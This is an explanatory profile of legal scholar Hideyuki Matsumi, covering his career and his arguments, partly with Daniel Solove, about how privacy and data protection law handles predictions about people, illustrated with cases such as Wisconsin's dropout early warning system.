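# Hideyuki Matsumi: career and work on prediction and data protection law

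## Who is Hideyuki Matsumi, and how did he come to study prediction?

Hideyuki (Yuki) Matsumi is a legal scholar working on privacy and data protection. He started out as a programmer, later earned three postgraduate law degrees, and joined the New York Bar. His doctoral research is at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB), in the Law, Science, Technology and Society (LSTS) research group. He studies what the law should do when an organisation uses personal data to predict what someone will do and then acts on the prediction, such as when a bank refuses a loan because its software predicts that the applicant will default.

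In this field, an inference is a new statement about a person derived from other data about that person or other people. If a shop concludes from a customer's purchases that she has a small child, it has made an inference. A prediction is an inference about the future, for instance that she will move to a bigger home next year. In *The Prediction Society* (2025), Matsumi and his co-author Daniel Solove, a law professor at George Washington University, treat predictions as one type of inference, and their argument depends on distinguishing them from other types. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since May 2018. It defines a broader term, profiling, as automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict aspects of a person, such as health or performance at work. It also defines the data subject as the person whom the data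 is about.

### From web programming to law

Matsumi began his career writing web applications and then became an information security consultant, according to *Hideyuki Matsumi*, an undated visiting scholar profile from George Washington University Law School. Neither that profile nor his Brussels university's profiles of him give employers or dates for this work, or mention a first degree.

There is less doubt about Matsumi's three law degrees, all LL.M.s (Master of Laws). One is from George Washington University, in intellectual property law. Another is from the University of California, Berkeley, with a certificate in law and technology. The third is from VUB, in international and European law with a specialisation in data law, and he graduated with great distinction.

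Matsumi took up prediction at George Washington, where Solove holds a chair in intellectual property and technology law. In *The Prediction Society*, a post on the blog of his privacy training company, TeachPrivacy, Solove announces the draft of their joint article and traces its origins to 2011, when Matsumi was his student. Solove supervised his thesis on predictive technologies and now calls it "way ahead of its time". He wrote this to introduce a paper he co-wrote, but the dates partly support his praise, since the thesis is from 2012, the year the European Commission first proposed the GDPR.

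Matsumi's own profiles give a slightly different impression. LSTS's *Hideyuki Matsumi* lists many interests, including information security, open-source software, genetic information and online abuse. It describes profiling and prediction as a recent focus, together with data brokers (firms that trade in personal data) and international data transfers. "Recent" doesn't fit well with his 2012 thesis and 2018 article on the same subject. Prediction was probably an early interest that he kept up alongside several others, and it became more prominent once he had a doctorate to write.

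His profile at George Washington University Law School reverses the order and lists two narrow topics first. The first is "predictions or the temporal dimension of privacy", meaning the difference it makes whether a statement about someone concerns the past, the present or the future. The second is "generated personal data", which presumably covers data that an organisation produces about people instead of collecting it from them. The two overlap a good deal, since a prediction about a person is generated data. According to the profile, his research concerns how automated decisions make people vulnerable, which harms their autonomy and the goals of society.

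Before Brussels he also worked at the University of Tokyo and at Toin University of Yokohama. The profiles don't include his titles or dates there, or any mention of a law firm, a client or a period in legal practice. His membership of the New York Bar means that he qualified as a lawyer in that state, but it doesn't show that he practiced.

### Brussels and the hospital project

The best date for his time in Brussels comes from a third-party copy of his Vrije Universiteit Brussel research portal page, *Hideyuki ("Yuki") MATSUMI*, which dates his master's degree to 1 September 2021. The thesis linked to that degree is dated 2020. He may have written it in one academic year and received the degree at the end of the next, but no public source confirms this.

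At VUB he belongs to LSTS and to a smaller unit within it, the Health and Ageing Law Lab (HALL). The lab studies data protection and the rights of data subjects in healthcare, and the law and ethics of using AI on patients and in the care of older people. Much of its work is in larger research projects, where it advises on legal compliance, ethics and data management for what engineers and doctors are building. It also runs an annual symposium on health, ethics, law and technology.

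Matsumi's project was HosmartAI, short for "Hospital Smart development based on AI". It ran from 13 January 2021 to 31 May 2024, according to AIODP's *HosmartAI*, an online project listing. CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, lists it under Horizon 2020, the EU's research funding programme at the time. The consortium's 24 core members, including five hospitals and four universities, set out to build a common platform where hospitals could find, test and combine AI tools and robots. They tested the results in eight large pilots, on conditions ranging from cancer and heart disease to premature birth. The final report, CORDIS's *Hospital Smart development based on AI*, lists many varied products, including software that spots abnormalities in video from a swallowed capsule camera, an automatic scheduler for radiotherapy appointments, and a humanoid robot that takes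 part in ward rounds.

Some of these tools come close to the subject of his doctorate. One is an app that predicts pre-term birth. Nobody can check its answer when it is produced, because the birth has not happened yet. Another tool, for obstructive coronary artery disease, appears to estimate whether a patient already has the condition, which a doctor can test with a scan. The project calls both "prediction", but in the vocabulary set out above, the app makes a prediction and the heart tool makes an inference about the present. There is no evidence that Matsumi worked on either tool or drew on them in his writing.

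His university's role in the project is clearer. CORDIS credits VUB with two reports in its list of the project's formal outputs. The first, due in the fourth month, was to analyse the indicators that the partners would use to judge their own methods on social and ethical responsibility, fundamental rights, data protection and privacy. The second, due in the twelfth month, was an impact assessment. It was to explain how the project would meet those requirements in practice, report on discussions with the people in charge of the technical tasks, and list mitigations where needed. The partners also planned a report monitoring such problems over the first two years.

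This is the usual work of the Health and Ageing Law Lab, whose profile page, *Hideyuki Matsumi*, lists him as part of the project. But CORDIS credits the reports to the university rather than to individuals, so his contribution to them is unknown.

### Editing the conference volumes

While at LSTS, Matsumi also became an editor of the book series from the Computers, Privacy and Data Protection conference (CPDP), an annual meeting of academics, regulators, companies and campaigners. Hart Publishing, a legal imprint of Bloomsbury, releases one volume for each conference.

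*Data Protection and Privacy, Volume 15: In Transitional Times* (Matsumi, Hallinan and colleagues, 2023) collects nine chapters from the conference held in Brussels in May 2022. Ine van Zeeland and Jo Pierson write about data protection risks in European retail banks, and Hunter Dorwart about whether people in China can enforce their data rights in court. Jerome Bellegarda, of Apple, writes about synthetic data, artificial records that imitate real ones so that engineers can train a model without exposing anybody. Two chapters deal with crime, one on money laundering and terrorist financing, the other on how investigators get personal data held by large technology companies. Wenlong Li and Jill Toh's chapter, on judgments involving the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, is probably the closest to Matsumi's own concerns. They treat the rights of data subjects as a tool platform workers can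 use to resist the companies they work for.

The following year's book, *Data Protection and Privacy, Volume 16: Ideas That Drive Our Digital World* (2024), has ten chapters. The first half is mostly about the GDPR after five years in force. Herwig Hofmann and Lisette Mustert look at how authorities enforce it, Stavroula Chatzipanagioti asks whether industry codes of conduct are a credible form of co-regulation, and Desara Dushi examines what happens when companies automate their replies to people who ask for a copy of their data. Another chapter surveys ways of measuring how much privacy synthetic data gives. The second half covers smart cities, the state as an "information platform", dark patterns (interface designs that steer users into choices they would not otherwise make), and whose interests count when a care system monitors older people by video. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European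 Data Protection Supervisor, supplied the closing remarks for both books.

Matsumi wrote none of the chapters in either volume, and no chapter title mentions prediction or profiling. The books are evidence of his standing in the European data protection community and of the people he associates with there, but they are not a source for his ideas.

Sources differ on who edited *Data Protection and Privacy, Volume 15* (2023) and *Data Protection and Privacy, Volume 16* (2024). The British Library's catalogue lists five editors for volume 15, with Matsumi first, followed by Dara Hallinan and Diana Dimitrova of the research institute FIZ Karlsruhe, Eleni Kosta of Tilburg University, and Paul De Hert, a VUB law professor and senior member of LSTS. A German bookseller lists the same five for both volumes, and the Japanese library catalogue CiNii also puts Matsumi first for both. The conference's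 web pages credit only Hallinan, Kosta and De Hert for each volume. The omission of Matsumi and Dimitrova both times looks more like a gap in the website than a real dispute over who edited the books. The two national library catalogues and the bookseller should carry more weight because they agree.

### Working with Solove again

More than ten years after the thesis, Matsumi and his former supervisor wrote *The Prediction Society*. They presented a draft at the 2023 Privacy Law Scholars Conference and published the final version in the *University of Illinois Law Review* in 2025. The draft's subtitle was "Algorithms and the Problems of Forecasting the Future", and they changed "Algorithms" to "AI" for the final version. They argue that the law tends to treat all inferences alike and does not deal with the problems that predictions about people raise.

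In a TeachPrivacy blog post about their joint paper, Solove calls Matsumi "the driving force behind this paper" and says that he himself "played but a supporting role", having joined because the issues fascinated him. Readers might otherwise assume that the ideas were mainly Solove's, since he is much better known. Solove had reason to be generous to a former student, and neither man has published a breakdown of who wrote what. The order of names doesn't settle the question, because Matsumi would come first alphabetically anyway. But Solove's account is consistent with Matsumi's earlier work, which included a thesis and a 2018 article on the subject.

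In the acknowledgements of *The Prediction Society*, both authors thank everybody at LSTS, and the individuals they name include Mireille Hildebrandt, a legal philosopher who has written on profiling for many years; Oscar Gandy, a communication scholar; and Dan Bouk, a historian. Matsumi also thanks "everyone who patiently listened and waited for me".

### His posts, and the unfinished doctorate

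Alongside the doctorate, Matsumi has worked in Japan as Project Associate Professor at Keio University's Graduate School of Media and Governance. "Project" in a Japanese academic title usually means a fixed-term appointment. The copied portal page from Vrije Universiteit Brussel lists a start date of 1 June 2022 and no end date. The post also appears in his George Washington profile and in CPDP's speaker page, *Hideyuki (“Yuki”) Matsumi*, but both are undated, so they cannot show that he still holds it. They also cannot show that he is still Visiting Scholar in Privacy and Technology Law at George Washington, though the university wrote its profile after he had started at Keio.

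It is unclear whether Matsumi has completed his doctorate. In August 2026 the LSTS website still listed him as a doctoral researcher. But the same profile lists his work on HosmartAI as current, more than two years after that project ended, so it seems out of date and is poor evidence of his status in 2026. The most recent dated statement is the author's note to the 2025 article, which lists him as a PhD candidate. None of his profiles includes a thesis title, a supervisor or a defence date. He may have finished or moved to another post since then.

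## Why does he say a prediction differs from other inferences about a person?

Matsumi distinguishes predictions from other inferences by whether a person can show that they are wrong. If a company wrongly infers that a woman is married, she knows it is wrong and can usually prove it. If the company predicts that she will get divorced within two years, she may find the idea absurd, but she can't prove it wrong because the two years have not passed. Matsumi drew this contrast in *Predictions and Privacy*, a 2018 article in the *Cumberland Law Review*, and argued that lawmakers should stop treating predictions and other inferences alike.

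### His six solo works

According to his own citations, Matsumi has written six works on the subject as sole author. The 62-page 2018 article appears to be the only one published in a journal. He dates it to 2017, but his university in Brussels gives the date as 4 April 2018. American law reviews usually number their volumes by academic year, which probably explains the difference.

The earliest of the six is his 2012 thesis, on what he called "future information". He then wrote a paper for the 2015 Privacy Law Scholars Conference, an annual meeting where authors bring drafts for others to criticise. According to the conference's *Historical Dates and Conference Hosts*, that year's meeting was held at the University of California, Berkeley, on 4 and 5 June, but it lists only the prize-winning papers, and his is not among them. His 2020 master's thesis in Brussels followed the journal article.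 Little more than a citation is publicly available for each of these three works.

The last two are conference papers from 2022. Matsumi took "The Failure of Rectification Rights" to the Privacy Law Scholars Conference in Boston on 2 June, where Jocelyn Aqua of the consultancy PwC led the discussion, according to the programme in *PLSC 2022*. The right to rectification is a data subject's right to have inaccurate personal data corrected. According to *Hideyuki Matsumi will be speaking at the Privacy Law Scholars Conference*, a notice from his research lab, HALL, the paper argues that this right fails to rectify inaccurate predictions.

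In September he presented "Prediction as Defamation: Is Predictive AI Asserting a Fact or Expressing an Opinion?" at We Robot, a conference on robots, law and policy. The University of Washington School of Law's *Coming This Fall* (2022) confirms him as a speaker but gives no titles. The title comes from a copy of the programme on a Norwegian blog, Skolerobot's *Flott tittel på en robotkonferanse, We Robot 2022, og interessant program* (2022). Neither paper seems to have appeared in a journal since. Their titles show where he took the idea after 2018. Each paper is about how a legal remedy that depends on showing that a statement is wrong applies to a statement about the future.

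### Vested and unvested

In property and pension law, a right vests once it no longer depends on a future event. Matsumi applies the word to facts. A fact about a person is vested if it is already settled, in the past or the present, and the person knows it or has a reasonable way to find out. Being married is vested, and so is having a blocked artery, even for a patient who doesn't know about it, because a scan can detect it.

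A matter that hasn't happened yet is unvested, and Matsumi divides unvested matters into two kinds. Some will eventually vest. In the divorce prediction, anyone can check at the end of the two years whether the couple is still married. Others will never vest, or are unlikely to. If the company drops the deadline and predicts only that the woman will get divorced one day, she can't refute it while the marriage lasts. A forecast of how an applicant would repay a loan has a similar problem if the bank refuses her the loan.

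Waiting therefore helps in one case but hardly at all in the other. Even where it helps, the help may come too late, because a lender acts on its forecast when it receives the application, not two years later.

In 2018 Matsumi still used "prediction" for both kinds of guess, calling guesses about existing facts "present predictions" and guesses about later events "future forecasting". He had narrowed the word's meaning by the time of *The Prediction Society*, but the division is the same.

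In 2018 Matsumi also made the stronger claim that forecasting is more dangerous than guessing at present facts because people are less able to confront it. This is only partly convincing. A person can correct a false statement about her marriage only if she learns that a company holds it, and often she won't. Häuselmann and Custers (2024), in *The Right to Rectification and Inferred Personal Data*, point out that companies treat inferred data as trade secrets and withhold it even from people who formally ask for their data. Someone who never hears of a false inference is no better placed than someone facing a forecast, so the difference Matsumi describes applies only once she has found out about the inference.

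### Two kinds of accuracy

If nobody can check a prediction against the facts, one can still ask whether the organisation made it properly. Matsumi therefore distinguishes substantive accuracy (whether a statement matches the facts) from procedural accuracy (whether the organisation used sound data and a valid method).

A streaming service might put the chance that a subscriber will watch a certain film at 80%. It can test its method by counting how many of the people to whom it gave that figure watched the film. If about 80% did, the method works and the figure is procedurally accurate. But the service could not have said beforehand who would be in the 20% who didn't watch. Nothing this subscriber does can prove the figure wrong, because if she skips the film, she is just one of that 20%.

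The problem starts when the service stops treating the figure as a probability and assumes she will watch the film. It will then be wrong about one subscriber in five, even if its method is sound. With a film, the result is a bad recommendation. Suppose instead that a bank accurately gives 1,000 applicants an 80% chance of defaulting and refuses them all. About 200 of them would have repaid. The bank would be wrong about each of those people even though its model was right, and none of them could prove it.

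Two methods can both be procedurally accurate and give different figures for the same person. A second service with different data about the subscriber might estimate her chance at 55%, and its estimates could be just as accurate across everyone it scores. She would have no way to tell which figure was true for her.

In the 2018 article, Matsumi wanted lawmakers to demand substantive accuracy about vested matters whenever that is reasonable, and to be less willing to accept a good procedure in its place. Substantive accuracy is impossible for matters that have not vested, so procedural accuracy might have to fill the gap. He was uneasy about relying on procedure there, and complained that companies are content with procedural protections even when their speculation about the future harms people and communities. The bank example supports his concern, because checks on a method protect applicants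 as a group from a bad model but do nothing for the 200.

### Correcting a prediction in Europe

The GDPR's two provisions on accuracy do not distinguish data about a person's future from data about their present. Article 5(1)(d) requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. It also requires that every reasonable step be taken to erase or rectify data that are inaccurate for the purposes of the processing. Article 16 gives the data subject the right to have inaccurate data rectified and incomplete data completed.

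A prediction about someone falls within these rules even if it turns out to be wrong. Mireille Hildebrandt, reviewing the draft of *The Prediction Society* for Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, notes that data need not be true to count as personal data under the GDPR. So the data subject has a right to rectify the prediction, but that right is hard to use.

Häuselmann and Custers explain that to use it, she has to supply correct data to replace the wrong data, with evidence that others can verify objectively. For a date of birth, she can send a birth certificate. For the divorce prediction, the replacement would be "will not get divorced within two years", which is also a prediction and just as impossible to prove. The organisation has a general duty to show that it complies with the accuracy principle, but in their reading this doesn't relieve her of the burden of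 proof when she asks for a correction. They call this the verifiability problem. Through a close reading of the rectification rules, they reach the same point Matsumi made in 2018.

A 2017 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice may offer a way round this problem. European regulators have said that "accurate" means accurate as a matter of fact, but in *Nowak*, a case about a candidate's answers in a professional exam, the court held that accuracy depends on the purpose of the processing. The purpose of an exam is to find out what the candidate knows, so his wrong answers were accurate data about him. On this approach, a credit score is accurate if it is good enough for deciding on loans, even though nobody could establish whether it is true of the applicant. Häuselmann and Custers would set a high standard for loans, insurance and jobs, and a much lower one for Netflix's recommendations.

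This is close to asking for procedural accuracy, and it gives the applicant an argument she would otherwise lack, that the bank's model is too crude for the decision it supports. But the GDPR sets no specific level of accuracy, and she would need to know a lot about a model that the bank has good reason to keep secret.

She can fall back on the last part of Article 16, which lets a person complete her data by "providing a supplementary statement". She might add that she has a new job, or that she missed payments because she was in hospital. This helps if someone reads the statement, or if the bank reruns its model with the new information. But the article doesn't require the bank to withdraw the prediction or reconsider its decision. She also has to argue that the bank's data are incomplete, when her complaint is that the bank is wrong about her.

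Wachter and Mittelstadt had already argued, in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), that the GDPR's rights to rectify, delete, object to and transfer data are all much weaker for inferences than for other data. They attribute this to the Court of Justice, which they say has confined data protection law to the data that go into a process and left the accuracy of the resulting decisions to other law. If they are right, a false inference that someone is married is also hard to correct, and the line between present and future explains only part of the problem. Matsumi's distinction still adds something to their account, because even if a court changed its mind and brought inferences fully under Article 16, the woman with the divorce prediction would be no better off.

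### Credit files and Californian profiles

American credit reporting law is perhaps the clearest example of the split, because one statute handles both kinds of statement. The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets consumers dispute the completeness or accuracy of any item in their credit file. The reporting agency must then investigate free of charge, usually within 30 days, and correct or delete anything it finds to be wrong or cannot verify. A record of a missed payment in March is vested, and this procedure suits it well.

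The act defines a credit score, by contrast, as a value that lenders use "to predict the likelihood of certain credit behaviors, including default". Consumers can obtain their score and the main factors that lowered it, but they have no matching procedure for disputing the score. If a borrower gets a false missed payment removed, her score may rise. But if every entry is correct, she has nothing to dispute, even if she believes that she will repay. An agency must delete an entry about the past that it can't verify, but the score stays, even though nobody can verify it when the lender uses it.

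California's legislature went further than most when it passed the Consumer Privacy Act in June 2018, two months after the date Matsumi's university gives for his article. The act counts inferences as personal information when a business draws them to build a profile of a consumer's preferences, behaviour, abilities and other characteristics. The listed characteristics include "predispositions", which is about as close as the list comes to mentioning the future. Since 2023, Californians have also had the right to ask businesses to correct inaccurate personal information, but the act doesn't specify what would make a predisposition inaccurate or what evidence a consumer should submit to show that it is.

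These statutes support Matsumi and Solove's complaint, in their joint article, that lawmakers have overlooked time. The two softened that complaint in revision. In the draft abstract, which Solove posted on TeachPrivacy, they wrote that privacy law as a whole "lacks a temporal dimension" and rests on a dichotomy between truth and falsity. In the abstract of the published version of *The Prediction Society*, they criticise "many laws" and drop the dichotomy. The narrower wording is easier to defend, because the American act's definition of a credit score does treat a score as a prediction, even if consumers get little from it.

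### Can a prediction be defamatory?

Defamation law is an alternative for damage to reputation, but it is hard to use against a forecast in the United States. Plaintiffs generally have to prove that the statement was false, and a forecast can't be proven false on the day someone makes it. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the US Supreme Court refused to exempt opinions as such, but it held that a statement on a matter of public concern must be provable as false, at least when the defendant belongs to the media.

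In an older case about a credit report, the reporting agency Dun & Bradstreet told several clients that Greenmoss Builders, a Vermont construction firm, had filed for bankruptcy. The report was false, and in 1985 the Supreme Court upheld the jury's award of damages. If the agency had instead said that Greenmoss would probably go bankrupt within two years, the harm might have been much the same, but the firm would have had no false statement to challenge. Its best hope would have been to find a false fact behind the forecast, such as a bill listed as unpaid that it had paid. Similarly, the borrower with the credit score can dispute the entries behind it but not the score itself.

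The subtitle of Matsumi's We Robot paper frames the question as a choice between asserting a fact and expressing an opinion. His answer is not public. Neither option fits a machine's forecast very well, because a lender that buys a score treats it as information rather than somebody's opinion, yet the score doesn't describe anything that has happened.

### When the wording changes

Matsumi concedes that a guess about the present can be reworded as one about the future. For example, a shop that infers a customer is pregnant could instead record that she will have a baby within six months. If the right to correct data depended on the tense of the verb, a company could avoid it by rewording the inference.

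In this example the editing doesn't work. If the customer isn't pregnant, a test refutes both statements, because she can't have a baby within six months unless she is pregnant now. Similarly, a borrower can refute a prediction that she will default on a loan by showing that she has already paid it off. Some statements about the future depend so heavily on a present fact that a person can disprove them today. The divorce prediction doesn't depend on any such fact. Being happily married now is evidence against it, but plenty of happily married people have divorced within two years.

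Companies can also word a prediction as a description of the present, which is probably the more common problem. By Matsumi's reasoning, "high-risk borrower" is a prediction because only the borrower's future payments could show whether it is right, even though it sounds like a description of her as she is now.

The distinction is easier to defend, then, if it depends on whether anything that exists today could settle the statement's truth, rather than on the statement's tense. This fits Matsumi's 2018 description of his scheme as sorting guesses by their degree of certainty. It also makes the boundary less sharp, since evidence can be more or less conclusive.

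Matsumi's account of vested inferences also has a weakness, because a settled fact doesn't guarantee that a person can correct a mistake about it. Häuselmann and Custers discuss software that infers emotions from a face or a voice. If it labels a job applicant as angry during an interview, she knows better than anyone whether she was, but she can't prove it because there is no objective record of what she felt. Her anger is vested by Matsumi's definition, since the matter is already settled, yet correcting the label is almost as hard for her as correcting the divorce prediction is for the woman in that example. His claim about the future is stronger. When nothing that exists today can settle a prediction, a person has no evidence to correct it with, however well lawmakers draft the right to correction.

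## What problems do he and Daniel Solove find in predictions about people?

Matsumi's solo work concentrated on the problem that nobody can show a prediction about a person is false before the event. In *The Prediction Society*, he and Solove add three other problems. They write about algorithmic prediction, in which machine learning software finds patterns in large amounts of personal data and an organisation uses those patterns to forecast what individuals will do.

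They posted the draft, dated 19 May 2023, on SSRN, an online repository for research papers. It describes the same four problems as the final version.

### Fossilization

Organisations use models trained on what happened to people in the past to make predictions about other people. If the past was unequal, the predictions repeat that inequality, and decisions based on them can prolong it. Matsumi and Solove call this the fossilization problem.

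One field they discuss is education, where American schools use early warning systems to find pupils who may drop out. Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS), launched in 2012, gave each pupil in the middle grades a score from 0 to 100 for the chance of finishing high school on time. According to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's help page for schools, *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, a pupil with a score of 60 has data very similar to those of earlier pupils, 60% of whom graduated on time.

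*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) reports that the model for eighth-graders in 2020–21 learned from children who had been in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16. If a school had hired better teachers since then, the model had no data on the results. The data it had included each pupil's race and whether the pupil qualified for free or reduced-price school lunches. Many teachers and administrators did not know this, according to The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023).

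The model exaggerated the risk for almost everyone, and most of all for White pupils, although one might expect it to do so for Black and Hispanic pupils. Among pupils whose real chance of graduating on time was 80%, White pupils had scores of around 35 and the others around 60. A school that helped the lowest-scoring pupils first would therefore have offered help to White pupils before others who needed it equally. Perdomo and colleagues could not tell whether this had widened the gap in graduation rates.

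In 2019–20 more than 94% of White pupils in Wisconsin graduated on time, compared with 75% of Black pupils, and five schools accounted for a tenth of the state's dropouts. Leaving these patterns out of a model would not have improved the five schools. Fossilization is a serious objection when an organisation uses a score to shut people out, as a lender does, but a weaker one when it uses the score to decide where to send tutors.

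### Unfalsifiability

Matsumi raised the unfalsifiability problem in his 2018 article, and it harms people most in criminal sentencing. In *Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court case, the defendant, Loomis, challenged a judge's use of software that rated him as likely to commit more crimes. Solove discusses the case in *Dangerous Oracles*, a May 2026 essay that he also posted on TeachPrivacy. Loomis could not show that he would not reoffend, so he argued instead that the rating came from statistics about other people and that he had a right to an individual sentence. The court rejected this argument because the judge made the final decision on the sentence.

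Solove thinks the case is worse than *Minority Report*, the film in which police arrest people for murders they have not yet committed. The film's psychics see a vision of the accused person, whereas he writes that using the sentencing software punishes people for crimes that others committed. This is a little unfair to the court, since Loomis was being sentenced for his own crime and the rating was one thing the judge considered. But it does describe any extra punishment given because of a risk rating.

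### The bus driver

In the draft, Matsumi and Solove use a bus driver to explain what they call the preemptive intervention problem. In their example, a bus company's software predicts that the driver will cause an accident, so the company takes him off the road. He then has no accident because he isn't driving. The company may count this as a success, but he would also have had no accident if the prediction had no basis.

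The company could test the software with a control group. It could take 200 drivers whom the software has flagged, choose 100 of them at random to take off the road, and leave the other 100 at work. If 30 of those still driving have an accident within a year, compared with five in every 100 unflagged drivers, the software has picked out drivers with a higher accident rate. Few companies would want to run this trial, because they would be putting passengers on buses with drivers they believed to be dangerous.

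Even a perfect trial couldn't show whether this driver would have had an accident. It would show that 30 in 100 drivers like him do, so he more likely would not have. Nobody can find out, because the company can't both remove him and leave him at work. An ordinary forecast can eventually be checked against the facts, even if too late to help. Here the company's decision prevents that check, so in Matsumi's terms the matter will never vest.

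Removing every flagged driver would also limit the company's own data. Its later records would cover only drivers the software rated as safe, so it would have no evidence for correcting the next version of the model if some of the removed drivers would have been fine.

### Self-fulfilling prophecies, and what happened in Wisconsin

A prediction can also bring about what it predicts. If a lender charges a borrower a higher interest rate because it expects her to default, her payments go up and she is more likely to default. In her Jotwell review, Mireille Hildebrandt connects this to the Thomas theorem, a maxim in sociology that situations people define as real are real in their consequences.

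Self-fulfilling prophecies are probably the hardest of the four problems to notice, because they look like correct predictions. Anyone who audits the accuracy of the lender's model will count the default in its favour. Matsumi reluctantly accepted procedural accuracy as a substitute for the facts, but it gives no protection here unless the auditor also asks how the borrower would have done at the ordinary rate.

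A "high risk" label could work in this way at school if teachers expected less of the pupil or the pupil gave up. Wisconsin intended its labels to have the opposite effect. Perdomo and colleagues write that the label ought to be a "self-negating prophecy," where a school sees the warning and gives the pupil extra help, and the pupil graduates after all.

The researchers could test this because the state used a fixed cutoff, labelling pupils high risk if their score plus its margin of error was less than 78.5. Pupils just below and just above the cutoff were practically alike, except that those below it were labelled high risk and those above it moderate risk. The researchers compared 1,888 pupils very close to the cutoff, all from districts that logged on to the system at least once a year. The high-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points,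 with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 11.6.

The label may therefore have helped pupils or had no effect. A large self-fulfilling effect is unlikely, at least for pupils near the cutoff. The method can't show how the label affected a pupil with a score of 30, whose teachers may have interpreted it quite differently. It also can't separate any help from any discouragement, and the two could have partly cancelled out.

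It isn't clear what help, if any, pupils received. The state recommended that schools start with the high-risk pupils and published a guide to the scores, but let schools decide what to do. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), nobody systematically collected data on how schools responded to the scores. Pupils often didn't know about the system. In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), two Black students describe being shocked to learn of it in the second half of their junior year, well after the age at which the state scored pupils. If that was typical, any harm would have come mostly through the adults who saw the labels.

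Wisconsin no longer provides the scores. The Department of Public Instruction told school districts in a letter that it would withdraw them from 12 October 2023 while it looked into tools that would better meet the needs of staff and students. The department did not mention accuracy or race in the letter. In August 2026 it still described the system's future on its website as under evaluation.

### How well can anyone predict a life?

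Matsumi and Solove also doubt that predictions about people are as good as the organisations using them believe. Part of their evidence is the Fragile Families Challenge, a 2017 research competition described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020). Competitors received almost 13,000 variables on each of 4,242 American families, collected between a child's birth and the age of nine. They had to predict six outcomes for each family when the child was 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. They could train their models on the actual outcomes for half of the families.

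The organisers received valid entries from 160 teams and scored them on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average for everybody. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means the squared errors are 20% smaller than they would be from guessing the average, so the typical error is only about a tenth smaller. A simple model with four variables, three about the mother and one about how the family was doing when the child was nine, did nearly as well as the best entries. Although the teams used very different methods, their predictions were closer to each other than the best predictions were to the truth.

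Salganik and colleagues tested only six outcomes and warned that others might be easier to predict. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) studied the same families and tried to predict 484 outcomes, using up to 15,160 models for each. Most outcomes were still not very predictable. For the more predictable ones, complex models typically did little better than a very simple one. The study used established machine learning methods, so its results don't show what newer ones could do. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (2026) suggests that more data about more people may not be enough for accurate prediction either.

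Other researchers have had more success. *LifeSentence* (2026) describes a language model trained on people's life histories. It cites life2vec, an earlier model that used registry data on six million Danes to find patterns that help predict death and other outcomes. In *Large language models predict cognition and education* (2025), researchers used essays by people born in Britain in 1958, and the models' predictions were close to or better than expert assessment.

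Wisconsin's scores were also useful for sorting pupils. Nearly 97% of pupils labeled low-risk graduated on time, against just under 70% of those labeled high-risk. When a pupil who graduated on time was compared with one who didn't, the one who graduated on time had the higher score about 80% of the time. Perdomo and colleagues argue that this challenges the belief that nobody can foresee who will drop out.

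These findings are consistent because sorting a population is easier than predicting what one member of it will do. A list that puts the likelier dropouts near the top is useful to a school with two counsellors and 300 new pupils. But it is a bad basis for telling a particular child that she will drop out, since more than two-thirds of the children with the worst label graduate on time. Once the researchers knew the school and the district, adding test scores, absences and other individual data improved the predictions only slightly. They argue that the state could have directed help just as well by choosing schools, without scoring individual pupils.

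### Ten million false accusations

The draft illustrates the effect of errors when an organisation makes predictions about a whole population. In its example, an algorithm predicts which of 100 million people will steal from an employer. It is wrong about 20% of them, and half of the errors are false accusations, so it wrongly flags 10 million people as future thieves. As with any forecast, none of them can prove it wrong. Matsumi and Solove remark that an employer would still be rational to follow the algorithm's recommendations.

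Whether that is right depends on how many of the 100 million really will steal, which can't be worked out from the error rate. The other 10 million errors are thieves whom the algorithm misses. The following results extend the example to two possible numbers of thieves.

| | 15 million thieves | 30 million thieves |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves flagged | 5 million | 20 million |
| Honest people flagged | 10 million | 10 million |
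| Share of flagged people who are honest | 67% | 33% |
| Share of unflagged people who will steal | 12% | 14% |
| Errors if the algorithm flagged nobody | 15 million | 30 million |

With 15 million thieves, two out of three flagged people are honest, so an employer who dismissed a worker because of the flag would probably be dismissing an honest person. Calling everyone honest would be right 85% of the time, more often than the algorithm. With 30 million thieves, a flagged person is more likely to be a thief than honest.

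Matsumi and Solove's remark still holds in a narrower form. Even with 15 million thieves, a flagged applicant is almost three times as likely to steal as an unflagged one, so an employer choosing between two otherwise equal candidates loses nothing by taking the one without the flag. Following the algorithm would be much less rational if good applicants were scarce, or if the person already worked there and had done nothing wrong. An employer can't determine from the 80% accuracy figure which of these situations it is in.

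The employer's alternative is a manager's judgment, which also goes wrong. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 families to find out why forecasts about people's lives fail, and in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* they include forecasts by human experts among those that fail. A manager's hunch that an applicant will steal is as impossible to refute as a score, can be as self-fulfilling, and is harder to check. Wisconsin's system left years of scores, which researchers used to discover that it ranked White pupils ahead of others at equal risk. A school counsellor with the same bias would probably have left no record of it.

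This is a good reason to compare an algorithm with whatever it would replace, as Salganik and colleagues advise policymakers to do. It doesn't resolve the four problems, but it means that most of them apply to any prediction someone acts on, whether or not a machine made it, and that machines mainly increase the scale.

### Power over the future

Each employer in the theft example makes a small and fairly sensible choice, but an honest person who has been flagged may find that every employer makes the same choice. Matsumi and Solove's broadest claim is that such choices add up. As more decisions come to depend on algorithmic predictions, they argue, people become less able to "author their own future", while the organisations that develop and use the systems gain power to shape it. They call the result a prediction society.

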